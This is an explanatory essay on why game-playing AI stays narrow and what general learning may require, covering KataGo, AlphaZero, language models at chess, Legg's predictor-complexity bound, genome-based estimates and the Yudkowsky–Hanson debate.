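Calling a program superhuman at a game normally means that it beats the best people in the positions that training and ordinary play produce. KataGo still seems superhuman in this sense. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, won a match against it two games to one with a two-stone handicap, which gives the weaker player a head start. His win led to headlines such as PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), Shin also had five hours for the final game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. He began that game with an estimated lead of 18.5 points and won by 11.5, so KataGo gained about seven points on him during play.

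A weakness that rarely comes up has little effect on a program's rating. Suppose a program wins 99% of its games against top players, and a blind spot then makes it lose one more game in every 10,000. By the Elo formula, its lead over those players shrinks by less than two points. But an opponent who knows how to reach the blind spot can do so in almost every game.

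## Why the skill stays within one task

AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go with the same training program, but the network that plays chess can't play either of the other games. "General" can therefore describe a training program that can learn many tasks, or a trained network that can perform many tasks with one set of weights. AlphaZero's training program is fairly general, but each of its networks plays only one game.

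### One program, separate networks

*Student of Games* points out that AlphaGo could not play chess, and that Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not play Go. The format of AlphaZero's networks alone rules out using the same weights for both games. The Go network takes 19×19 grids as input and has 362 policy outputs, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The chess network takes 8×8 grids and has 4,672 policy outputs, because a chess move needs a starting square as well as a direction and distance. Even with a common format, what the chess weights store about rooks and pawns would be of little use in Go.

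Adapting the training program to a new game takes little extra code: the rules, an encoding of positions and moves, and a few changed settings. People write this code, so they decide what counts as a position, a move and a win before training begins.

Researchers have since made the method more general. *AlphaDDA* lists versions for games with chance, for games with more than two players and for actions that vary continuously. It also describes MuZero, a successor that is not given the rules and learns its own model of how moves change the game. These methods still require training a network for each new game.

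### What the successes have in common

TD-Gammon, AlphaZero and the racing drones all had inputs and actions in a fixed format, an exact score that took little computation, a fast and fairly accurate simulator, and tests that resembled their training.

Because its inputs have a fixed form, a network doesn't have to work out what matters, but it can't react to anything the inputs leave out. MonoRace's inputs described its own motion and the next gate but not other drones, so it couldn't avoid the collision that left it third in the four-drone race. According to Bahnam and colleagues, it took off first, flew more than twice as fast as the slowest drone, and then had to lap the others. More training with the same inputs could not have taught it to avoid them.

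Poker is incompatible with AlphaZero's format for a different reason. The search needs to know the exact position, but a poker player doesn't know the opponents' cards. *Student of Games* notes that AlphaZero could not play poker despite its success at chess and Go.

An exact score lets a program grade millions of attempts without human help, but conversation has no such score. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared language models by how often a judge preferred their answers to those of a reference model. A model trained on 230,000 questions with checkable answers won 30% of these comparisons. Another model of the same size, trained on only 5,000 chat prompts, won 61%. Its rewards came from a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will like. Training on approximate scores for chat was therefore more useful for conversation than training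 on exact scores for other questions. The judge was also a language model, so these results reflect its preferences rather than an exact measure of quality.

A simulator supplies experience that would be too slow or expensive to collect in reality. *Advanced Reinforcement Learning and Its Connections with Brain Neuroscience* says games are such good testbeds because their simulators are good or even perfect and supply unlimited data. MonoRace's simulator was good at predicting lap times but worse at predicting crashes. Each of the six control networks finished about 90 of 100 simulated flights, even when Bahnam and colleagues varied the drone's properties by up to 30%. But the control network treats the drone's estimated position as exact, and the simulator doesn't accurately reproduce the vision system's errors, which caused some of the real crashes.

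The last condition, that tests resemble training, often fails without anyone noticing, as KataGo's losses to amateur-level opponents showed. MonoRace's limit is easier to see because its software relies on the corners of the gates, and a round gate has none. Human pilots can fly through gates of a new shape without retraining. Bahnam and colleagues suggest training a network to estimate a gate's position directly from the image. Computer-generated examples would be easy to make, but refining the network on real flights would be harder because nobody would know the gate's exact position relative to the drone.

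These conditions make a skill easier to train but also keep it narrow. Every example comes from one task, in a format that fits only that task, and the score rewards nothing else. Not all of the conditions are necessary. MuZero learns without being given the rules, and a network can get better at conversation by training on an approximate score.

### General language models at chess

Large language models are much more general. The same weights can translate, write code and solve maths problems, and can play chess if a program sends them the position as text. Until recently, they played chess badly. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), the only model to outperform the average chess.com player, who had a rating of just 611, was OpenAI's o3.

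They have improved quickly since then. On chessbenchllm, a small public leaderboard, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) is rated 345 and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) is rated 1,963. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* also reports a large improvement between these two generations. In late 2026, the leaderboard's best language model was Gemini 4 Carbon with 2,243, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 1,996 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 1,867. The site estimates that GPT-6 Astra's rating corresponds to about 1,760 in ordinary tournaments, the level of a club player.

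Specialised networks are still far ahead of language models at chess. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had language models play 32 games each against eight chess programs and rated them on the Lichess scale. They also built Queen, a language model with a Leela chess network inside it. The rating for the Leela network alone comes from *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), a Novaknown article about their work.

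| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Leela network alone, 240 million weights | 2,987 |
| Median grandmaster | 2,730 |
| Queen, 4 billion weights | 2,697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,822 |

By the Elo formula, the Leela network would score about 99% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it chooses its moves without search.

Smaller differences in the table are less reliable. A rating based on 32 games could easily be off by more than 100 points. The grandmasters' ratings also come from blitz games against people, while the models played only against programs. For the searchless transformer of Ruoss and colleagues, ratings from those two kinds of opponents differed by about 600 points. The chessbenchllm ratings agree with those of Bhaskar and colleagues for Gemini 3.1 Pro (2,178) but are almost 500 points lower for GPT-5.6 Sol (1,587).

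Results from one old model suggest that language models are weak at chess mainly because of what they train on. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a language model from 2023, has a chessbenchllm rating of 1,643, slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol's. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reports that it predicts the next move without any written reasoning, and that chess games are plentiful but developers rarely emphasise them in training.

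The researchers also tested what happens when a general model does get chess training. They trained a language model with 7 billion weights on chess data, then used reinforcement learning with rewards calculated by a chess program. The tasks were to play a move, find the best or worst of five moves, and list a piece's legal moves. On several of these tasks, the trained model beat gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with about 17 times as many weights.

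The best training data contained almost no prose. Training on either the best move alone or the best line of four to six moves, counting both players' moves, led to strong play. But after training on single moves, the model's written reasoning often didn't match the move it chose, while training on whole lines kept the two consistent. Examples that explained an alpha–beta search in words made the model worse, probably because they contained many stock phrases and few moves or evaluations.

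### What a specialist gains by ignoring everything else

Queen shows how much a general model can gain from a specialist. Bhaskar and colleagues connected the Leela network to a language model with 3 billion weights by adding about 470 million new weights. They first trained the new weights on questions such as which pieces stand on a certain file, or which pieces would attack a square after a given series of moves. They then trained the system on about 8,400 explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol.

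The chess knowledge came from the Leela network, but the language model had to learn to use it. At this stage, the system had a rating of 1,782, and its first move avoided a serious mistake in 73.9% of tactical puzzles. When the researchers replaced the Leela network with a description of the position in words, the puzzle figure fell to 9.7%, and the model lost all 32 games. A version that kept the network but skipped the questions also lost every game.

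Novaknown says that removing the Leela network lowered the rating by 2,183 points, which is misleading because that figure compares the finished Queen with a version that had missed seven further rounds of training. That version's rating of 514, which appears in the article's title, should be compared with 1,782 instead. Even then, 514 is only the rating that the researchers' method gives to a model that loses every game.

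In each of the seven rounds, the model explained the positions after three candidate moves, a second language model merged these explanations into one, and the system trained on the result. This training raised the system's rating to 2,697, still 290 points below that of the chess network inside it. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the gap to how hard it is to put expert knowledge into words.

A specialist avoids this problem because it never has to use words. The Leela network, for example, receives exactly 64 inputs, one per square. A language model's usual tokens split the names of squares inconsistently, and words like "bishop" and "knight" also have meanings outside chess, so Bhaskar and colleagues had to add special tokens for the squares and pieces.

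A chess program can also restrict a specialised network to legal moves, while a language model has to work out which moves are legal. Claude Fable 5.2's first attempt at a move is legal 98.2% of the time on chessbenchllm. If its errors are independent, about half of 40-move games will include at least one illegal first attempt.

A specialist also needs much less computation per move. Bhaskar and colleagues often spent more than $15 on a game with GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas a network like Leela's chooses each move in a single pass.

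A specialist network can do only its task. The Leela network can't explain a move or answer a question about it. Queen can, but when GPT-5.6 Sol graded the explanations, it gave Queen's use of chess concepts 2.76 out of 5 and its own 3.61. The comparison may be biased because GPT-5.6 Sol was grading itself.

General models can also write specialised programs instead of doing the task themselves. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) tested chess programs that AI coding agents had written in many languages. The best, written in Java, had a rating of 2,096, but another Java program reached only 1,509. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave language models an hour to write a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft: Brood War. GPT-6 Astra's programs did best overall but won only 7% of their games against three of the strongest programs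 written by people. In both cases, the general model produces a separate specialist for each task, much as AlphaZero's training program does.

### Mathematics and programming

Mathematics and programming meet these conditions better than most fields outside games. A computer can compare an answer with the correct one, run code against tests, or check a formal proof step by step. These checks take little enough computation that a computer can grade a huge number of attempts. Some of them are less reliable than the rules of chess, since faulty reasoning can lead to the right number and faulty code can pass incomplete tests.

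Language models have become extremely good at such tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level maths problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a computer-security test. The model has also helped solve long-standing problems in mathematics.

The same model plays chess only as well as a club player, although chess has an exact score and a perfect simulator. These make the skill easy to train, but developers still have to train the model on chess.

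### Transfer from checkable tasks to other skills

Unlike AlphaZero's networks, a language model uses the same weights and text format for every task, so training on one task can help or harm the others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, evaluated more than 20 models trained for reasoning. Most of those that did well at maths had not become better at other things.

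The training method seemed to make the biggest difference. To test this, the researchers trained a model with 14 billion weights on the same maths problems in two ways. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, and the other learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers:

| Training | Maths | Programming | Tasks that need little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
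| None | 27.7% | 29.7% | 45.7% |
| Imitating solutions | 49.8% | 21.9% | 21.1% |
| Rewards for correct answers | 53.8% | 40.6% | 53.2% |

The programming scores come from one test, and the other scores are averages of four tests. The last column covers skills such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation.

Huan and colleagues think that imitation disturbs more of what a model already knows than reinforcement learning does. Imitation changed the model's word probabilities much more, which supports this view, but their measurements of the network's internal activity fit it less well. On tasks that need little reasoning, the two methods shifted that activity by almost the same amount (38.2 and 36.9 on their scale), although imitation more than halved the scores and reinforcement learning raised them.

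Yin and colleagues also found that rewarding a model for correct maths answers can improve its programming. They trained a 4-billion-weight model on 5,000 competition problems, almost none of which involved code. Its score on a programming test rose from 58.5% to 82.9%, and its maths score rose from 71.6% to 79.8%. But its score on difficult science questions stayed at 43.4%.

It isn't clear that the programming gain came from learning mathematics. Training the same model on chat prompts with a reward model raised its programming score to 82.3% and its maths score to 79.2%, almost exactly as much as the maths training did. Both kinds of training may have mainly taught the model to use abilities it already had. Yin and colleagues showed that the model made fewer reasoning errors after training and that better formatting explained little of the gain, but they checked this only for maths.

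Training on one field can also help another without the reverse being true. Zhu and colleagues calculated guaranteed accuracies for language models with very small updates, and tested each update on the other fields. Training on maths helped in every other field. On general-knowledge questions, it raised the guaranteed accuracy to 25.9 points above the original model's accuracy. Training on other subjects did little for maths or made it worse, which seems to conflict with the gains Yin and colleagues found from chat prompts. However, their starting model had not yet learned to follow instructions, so almost any training could have helped it. Database queries were the most isolated field. Training on them left the guaranteed accuracy in maths 4 points below the original model's, and training on other fields never brought the guaranteed accuracy on database queries above 13%.

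## How many bits a general learner needs

A network like Leela's can be small partly because it only has to play chess. A general learner has to handle tasks that nobody specified in advance, so it may need a much longer description. Nobody knows the minimum length. A mathematical lower bound exists, but only for a very demanding kind of generality. The human genome provides a rough estimate, because people are general learners and the genome takes up less than a gigabyte.

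### The sequence that does the opposite

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, studied programs that read all the bits of a sequence so far and predict whether the next one is 0 or 1. A program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however long that takes. Legg gave the programs unlimited time, memory and data, so only their length mattered. He argues that the results also apply to programs that seek rewards, since those programs have to predict which actions will lead to a reward.

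Ray Solomonoff had already described an ideal method that quickly learns any sequence a program can generate. The method has a short definition, but no computer can carry it out. Legg proved that no short program can take its place. If a predictor p can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits, then

K(p) > n − c

Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, which for a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. The constant c depends on neither p nor n.

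To prove this, take any predictor p and build a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of what p predicts:

x₁ = 1 − p(no bits), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), …

Suppose p always predicts whichever bit has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie. It first predicts 0, so the sequence starts with 1. It then predicts 1, so the next bit is 0. The counts are now tied, so p predicts 0 and the third bit is 1. The sequence is 101010…, which a person would work out after a few bits, but p gets every bit wrong. A better predictor would notice the alternation, but it would still get every bit wrong on the sequence made from the opposites of its own predictions.

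A program can generate the opposite sequence by running p and flipping each answer. This takes the code of p and a few extra lines, so the complexity of the sequence is less than K(p) + c. But p never learns this sequence, so if p can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n, this one must have a complexity greater than n. So n is less than K(p) + c, which is the theorem.

For example, a 10-kilobyte predictor has 80,000 bits. If the extra lines take 500 bits, an 80,500-bit program can generate a sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every step. A partly random predictor still does no better than tossing a coin, because the program can calculate which bit the predictor is less likely to choose. Unlike the no-free-lunch theorems, this result doesn't depend on most of the data being random.

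Legg also showed that little more than n bits are enough. His predictor runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and copies one whose output matches the sequence so far. Some programs stop printing, and no general method can tell which ones, so the predictor could wait for them forever. To avoid this, it stores the number of programs that never stop printing. Once that many programs have printed enough bits, it stops waiting for the rest. For n = 80,000, storing this number takes about 80,034 bits, and the rest of the predictor has a fixed length. The predictor is useless in practice, because no general method can calculate the number and no computer could run that many programs.

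A short predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. If a sequence repeats the same million random bits forever, its shortest description has about a million bits, but a short program that looks for repetition will learn to predict it.

### The limit on proofs

In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. Legg found statements of this kind about predictors. Every such system has a limit m. If n is greater than m, the system can't prove that any particular program learns all sequences with a complexity of up to n, although programs that do this exist.

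The argument resembles the earlier proof that no program can compute K(x) for every x. A program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop when it finds a proof that some predictor p can learn every sequence up to complexity n, and print p. This search program needs a fixed amount of code plus a few bits to state n. If it ever stopped, it would be a short description of p. But p must have a complexity of more than n − c, which is greater than the length of the search program when n is large. The search therefore never stops for large n, and no such proof exists.

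Legg estimates that m is on the order of 1,000 bits, or about 125 bytes, for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. However, the theorem only rules out proofs of this one sweeping guarantee. People can still build a strong learner, test it, and prove weaker guarantees about it, such as the Occam bound.

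### Whether the bound matters in practice

The opposite sequence is an artificial threat, since generating it requires a copy of the predictor. Something similar happens when an opponent can study a program. The programs trained to beat KataGo played against a fixed copy of it and found positions that it misjudged. But the weather and the grammar of a language don't adapt to whoever is predicting them.

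No short predictor can learn certain individual sequences, but Legg proved that these sequences are extremely slow to generate. Suppose that, from some point on, a program always prints the nth bit of a sequence within 2ⁿ steps. Then a single short predictor can learn every such sequence by trying all programs of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. If only long predictors can learn a sequence, any program that generates it must therefore exceed the 2ⁿ limit for infinitely many bits. At the 300th bit, the limit is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

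Generating a predictor's opposite sequence takes about as long as making the predictions, because flipping each predicted bit takes almost no work. If a neural network makes a prediction every millisecond, a computer can produce its opposite sequence at nearly 1,000 bits a second. Legg points out that his bound therefore also holds for measures of complexity that count computing time.

A better reason to doubt the bound's relevance is that a useful learner only has to handle the regularities of the actual world. A human brain that a computer could simulate would also have an opposite sequence, yet people are the standard example of general intelligence. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick's argument from physics suggests that many of the world's regularities have short descriptions, but nobody knows what n would cover them. The theorem shows that greater generality eventually requires more bits, but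 not how many bits human-level learning requires.

### The genetic difference between people and chimpanzees

In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook on neural networks, Nielsen uses the genome to estimate how many bits a general learner needs. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million of roughly 3 billion base pairs. Each base pair is one of four letters and takes 2 bits, so the difference is 250 million bits. Nobody knows how much of it affects the brain. Nielsen assumes half for the sake of argument, which leaves 125 million bits, or about 16 megabytes. English text carries about 1 bit per letter, so this equals about 25 million words, or 30 copies of the King James Bible.

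Nielsen estimates that a direct description of the brain's wiring, with ten numbers for each of its 100 trillion connections, would take about 7 × 10¹⁶ bits, more than 500 million times as many.

His genetic figure could be too high or too low. *Comparing the human and chimpanzee genomes*, by Varki and Altheide, puts the difference at about 35 million single-letter changes, plus about 90 million letters that one species has gained or lost. Most of these differences probably have no effect on the brain or anything else. *Initial sequence of the chimpanzee genome and comparison with the human genome* (Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium, 2005) attributes most of them to random drift and describes only a minority as functionally important.

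On the other hand, 2 bits specify a letter but not its location. Marking 35 million places among 3 billion takes about 8 bits per place, which adds about 275 million bits. Newer data also show larger differences between species. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, found that 12.5% to 27.3% of an ape genome has no simple one-to-one match in the genomes they compared it with. Even 12.5% would be about 375 million base pairs, three times Nielsen's number. But much of this DNA is repetitive, so it can be compressed, and some of the mismatch arises because repeats are hard to align.

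The larger problem is that the estimate covers only what a human brain adds to a chimpanzee's, and chimpanzees are already capable learners. Similarly, the 26 bytes that improved a language model's maths score were useless without the 15 gigabytes of the original model. Nielsen accepts that the key to intelligence might lie in the DNA that both species share, but guesses that it doesn't.

The whole human genome gives a safer upper limit. Its 3 billion base pairs hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, for the rest of the body as well as the brain. Turing estimated that a program that can hold a conversation would need a billion bits, which is between this limit and Nielsen's figure.

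### The genomic bottleneck

In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) calls the mismatch between the small genome and the brain's huge wiring diagram the genomic bottleneck. He counts only the bits needed to specify each connection's target. Picking one of 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits, so 10¹⁴ connections take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. He puts the shortfall at six orders of magnitude or more, though the genome's 6 billion bits are closer to 600,000 times too few.

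Some animals don't have this problem. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, calculate that a full table of their connections would take about 90,000 bits:

| What the bits describe | Bits | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm: which neurons connect | 90,000 | 11 kilobytes |
| Human–chimpanzee brain difference (Nielsen) | 125 million | 16 megabytes |
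| Roundworm genome | 200 million | 25 megabytes |
| Human genome | 6 billion | 750 megabytes |
| Human brain: where each connection leads (Zador) | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 460 terabytes |
| Human brain: ten numbers per connection (Nielsen) | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 8,750 terabytes |

The worm's genome could hold its wiring table 2,000 times over, and worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring. The human genome is only about 30 times larger than the worm's, which is too small to list the brain's connections, so it has to contain rules for growing them. Such rules can be very short. "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" would wire a grid of any size, although Zador remarks that the resulting brain would not be very interesting. He suggests a more interesting rule, "find the network that plays Go as well as possible", given the rules of the game, and cites AlphaZero.

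But Zador thinks the genome contains more than a short general learning rule, because he argues that most animal behaviour is innate. Spiders can hunt from birth, and colts can walk within hours. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. The genome must therefore also contain specific knowledge, which evolution has accumulated from the lives of many animals over hundreds of millions of years.

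Learning then builds on this inherited structure. Young rats have an innate ability to form an internal map of their surroundings, and they do so the first time they leave the nest, but the map's content depends on where they are. If Zador is right, the genome is partly a training program and partly a compressed record of earlier training. Its length, like that of AlphaZero's code, is a poor guide to how much work it took to find.

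### Visual input to the auditory cortex

The genome needs fewer rules if different parts of the brain develop in the same way. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) describes the best-known test of whether they do. The researchers operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound to the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex then received signals from the eyes.

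In a normal visual cortex, each neuron responds best to lines at a certain angle, and neurons that prefer similar angles lie close together. In the grown ferrets, the researchers found the same kind of arrangement in the rewired auditory cortex. Its neurons were as selective about angles as those in normal visual cortex, but the map they formed was less orderly. It had about 1.1 pinwheels (points around which all the preferred angles meet) per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in normal visual cortex. The maps come from four rewired and three normal animals.

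The input had also changed the wiring inside the cortex. Long-range connections from one spot in the rewired auditory cortex reached about 12 separate patches of neurons, as in the visual cortex, compared with about four in a normal auditory cortex.

In a follow-up study, rewired ferrets responded to lights as something seen rather than heard, even when they had to rely mainly on the new pathway. They lost this ability when researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. Nielsen takes the rewiring experiments as limited evidence that a few common principles govern how different parts of the brain learn. He cautions that the tests covered only very basic vision.

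Makin and Krakauer (2023) offer another explanation of the results in *Against cortical reorganisation*. Auditory and visual cortex have similar circuits to begin with, so the auditory cortex may have applied its usual processing to a new input. Nobody knows whether the experiment would have worked in the prefrontal cortex, which is built differently. The ferrets' behaviour showed that they could detect a light, but not that they used the new map of angles.

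Some researchers argue that inherited structure limits what each part of the cortex can do, even early in life. Babies who have a stroke around birth often have lasting disabilities, although their brains are still developing. Some develop normal language after damage to the left side of the brain, with the right side taking on more of the work. But the right side already takes part in language in healthy people.

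Face processing is further evidence for specialised brain regions. In people and monkeys, one area of the cortex responds selectively to faces, and Zador notes that people with damage to this area permanently lose some of their ability to process faces. Monkeys raised without seeing faces still prefer them the first time they see them. Nielsen adds that many abilities depend on particular brain areas that seem to be in much the same place in everyone, and that all known cultures share features such as music, dance, pronouns and verbs.

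The two readings of the ferret experiment differ less than they seem to in the number of bits they imply. If the auditory and visual cortex share a basic circuit, the genome can encode it once and use it in both places, whether or not either area can take over any other function. Each specialised region needs extra instructions, but nobody has measured how many.

### Networks grown from a small genome

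Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a short set of wiring rules can produce a network that works from the start. They gave every unit in a large network a binary label. A much smaller network, the "genome", takes the labels of two units and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of connected units sets the large network's weights.

The training program trains the large network on the task for a short time, then trains the genome network to reproduce the resulting weights. The genome's imperfect copy becomes the large network's starting point for the next round. For handwritten digits, the researchers repeated this 500 times.

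| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Accuracy before further training | Accuracy of a normally trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Both tasks have ten classes, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The 322-fold compression leaves 1,973 numbers, or about 8 kilobytes. When the researchers shuffled the weights generated for the digit task, accuracy fell to chance, so the genome encoded the pattern of connections and not just the typical size of the weights.

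Networks trained by rewards could also be compressed, but by very different amounts. On the video game BeamRider, a network with 3.3 million weights played almost as well as a fully trained one after about 3,500-fold compression. For a simulated running cheetah, the main result used only 4.9-fold compression. The cheetah often learned to tumble or slide on its back when controlled by uncompressed networks, but ran normally with compressed ones. The compressed networks also adapted faster when the researchers raised gravity by 50%.

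These were all narrow tasks, and the evidence that a genome helps with learning something new is mixed. The network for photographs began with a higher score but then learned no faster than an ordinary network with the same score. A genome trained on digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothing. But when a network moved from photographs to house numbers, the generated weights helped as much as a direct copy of all the trained weights, although the genome had 92 times fewer numbers. When the researchers transferred only the first two layers, the genome's version learned faster than the direct copy, but transferring only the last two made learning slower than starting from random weights.

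Later work has extended the method. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a variant in which the genome stores probabilities for each connection's strength instead of a fixed value. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that a small network generated a network with memory that performed as well as one trained directly. The generated network's weights were also far more compressible. One of the paper's two tasks was parity, the function that seems to have caused AlphaZero's method to fail on Nim.

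Even 3,500-fold compression is far below the human brain's factor of 600,000. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that the method could go much further, because the labels lengthen slowly as the network grows. Ten bits are enough to label 1,000 units, and 37 bits can label all the neurons in a brain. But the label length only sets the minimum size of the genome's input, and a network with more complicated wiring may also need a larger genome.

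### What the genome leaves out

A genome does nothing without a cell to read it. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the cell corresponds to the programming language. Counting only the DNA leaves out information, like counting a few pages of code without the software libraries they use. *Complex computation from developmental priors* describes the way development unpacks a genome into working circuits as a mystery.

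Worms and people use much of the same basic cell machinery, so it probably contains little that is specific to human intelligence. The machinery matters even less when comparing people with chimpanzees, because their cells read DNA in almost the same way. But an estimate based on DNA alone may not apply to a computer, because programmers would have to write code for whatever growing cells do by themselves, and that code could be long.

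Counting the bits in the genome also leaves out experience. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) describes the genome as a compact program for growing connections, which brain activity and experience then refine. Nielsen notes that children need good nutrition and a stimulating environment to reach their intellectual potential. The genome is therefore more like the 100 lines of ImageNet training code, which need photographs to train a network, than like AlphaZero's self-contained training program.

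Much of a person's experience also comes from other people. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimate that people store about 1.5 megabytes of information about their language, which is small compared with the 750 megabytes of the genome. But a child has to learn the words from others, along with arithmetic, writing and the rules of chess.

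## Whether general intelligence needs a complex design

AlphaGo Zero became the strongest Go player in the world without training on any human games. In October 2017, its success revived an old argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, and Robin Hanson, an economist. Yudkowsky expected a few good algorithms to supply most of the power of a general intelligence, while Hanson expected such a system to need a lot of detailed knowledge and many specialised parts.

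### The exchange over AlphaGo Zero

The two had been debating "foom", the idea that one AI system could improve so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world. Whether this could happen depends partly on how complex a general intelligence has to be. If it needs only a few good ideas, the team that finds the last one could pull far ahead. If it needs thousands of specialised parts, many companies would have to build them, and no single team could get far ahead.

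In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. The program had a simpler design than the original AlphaGo but played better. It got stronger by doing without the opening sequences and tactics that people had developed and passed down over centuries. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to be arguing that such accumulated knowledge would stop AI from advancing rapidly in many fields at once. Yudkowsky also noted that in about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any person, without any of them rewriting its own code.

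Hanson replied that computing has long had simple, general tools that outperform people at specific tasks. A short program can sort a list far faster than any person. Linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent to data, predicts better than people in many fields, and it relies on a simpler general tool, matrix inversion. Hanson thought AlphaGo Zero was an impressive addition to these tools, but he doubted it was anywhere near the last one general intelligence would need.

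He agreed that the basic design can matter a lot for a single tool. But programmers solve most problems by combining many tools, and their main difficulty is managing the combination. He expected broad AI systems to be similar and to get most of their power from a large amount of detail. He accepted that neither view could easily be proved wrong.

Game programs have improved both through a few large changes and through many smaller ones. Two changes to AlphaGo Zero's network added about 600 Elo points each. Arimaa is a board game designed to be hard for computers, and a comment under Hanson's earlier post about AlphaGo, on his blog Overcoming Bias, says the program that won a prize challenge in the game had gained about 400 points over the previous year. A couple of changes added 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and many added less.

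Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about human evolution. Yudkowsky thought people have a better brain design than chimpanzees. Hanson thought people made a one-time gain when they became able to accumulate culture. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Peter McCluskey sided with Hanson, citing *The Secret of Our Success*, a book by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. According to McCluskey's summary, three-year-old children score slightly worse than three-year-old chimpanzees on most parts of IQ-like tests, and do better only at learning from others.

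This evidence fits Hanson's account of where human knowledge comes from, but it doesn't show that the brain needs a complex design. An ability to learn from others could have a fairly short description. Children's brains also develop more slowly than chimpanzees' brains, so a comparison at age three may miss differences that appear later.

### Many mechanisms or one principle

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued that intelligence needs a complex design in his "Society of Mind" theory of the 1970s and 1980s. He described the mind as a large collection of simple but very different processes, and wrote of intelligence, "The trick is that there is no trick." He later supported this with anatomy, pointing out that the brain has hundreds of regions with different structures, many of which play different roles in mental life.

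Nielsen finds this argument interesting but not convincing, because different structures can arise from a common principle. Planets and comets move in very different ways, yet Newton explained both with a single law of gravity. Similarly, the periodic table organised a wide variety of chemical substances, which quantum mechanics later explained.

Newton's law of gravity is short, but predicting where the planets will be also requires measurements of their current positions, velocities and masses. A simple principle can therefore explain a system whose full description is long. In a neural network, the learning rule corresponds to the law, and the training data corresponds to the measurements.

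Nielsen would like there to be a simple algorithm for intelligence, mainly because he thinks optimistic researchers discover more. But he doesn't believe anyone will find a program of up to a thousand lines, or a very easily described neural network, that matches human thinking. He still recommends working as if such a program or network existed, since researchers might learn enough from the search to write a longer program that succeeds. He expects intelligence to require many simple, powerful ideas, and quotes the mathematician Jack Schwartz, who said that some of the necessary developments might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away".

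### The case against deep networks

How many ideas general intelligence needs is a separate question from whether neural networks are a good place to look for them. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*) argues that neural networks are not a good place to look. It defines artificial general intelligence as a system that could do any intellectual task a person can, faster and better. It reviews game-playing programs, image generators and chatbots, and argues that their shared design prevents them from becoming general.

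One of Sublime's examples is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. It beat top players, but at first it could play only one of the game's three sides, and only on maps used in its training. People who know the game can play on a new map without difficulty.

Sublime attributes such failures partly to the fixed inputs and outputs of neural networks, because changing the format means training the network again from scratch. This constrains AlphaZero, whose Go network can't receive a chess position. But a fixed format can still be used for many tasks. A language model always receives and produces tokens, which can express a proof, a computer program, a chess move or a command to another program. Engineers can also add new inputs without starting again, as they did when they connected a Leela chess network to a language model to make Queen. They had to train the connection,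 but they kept what both networks had already learned.

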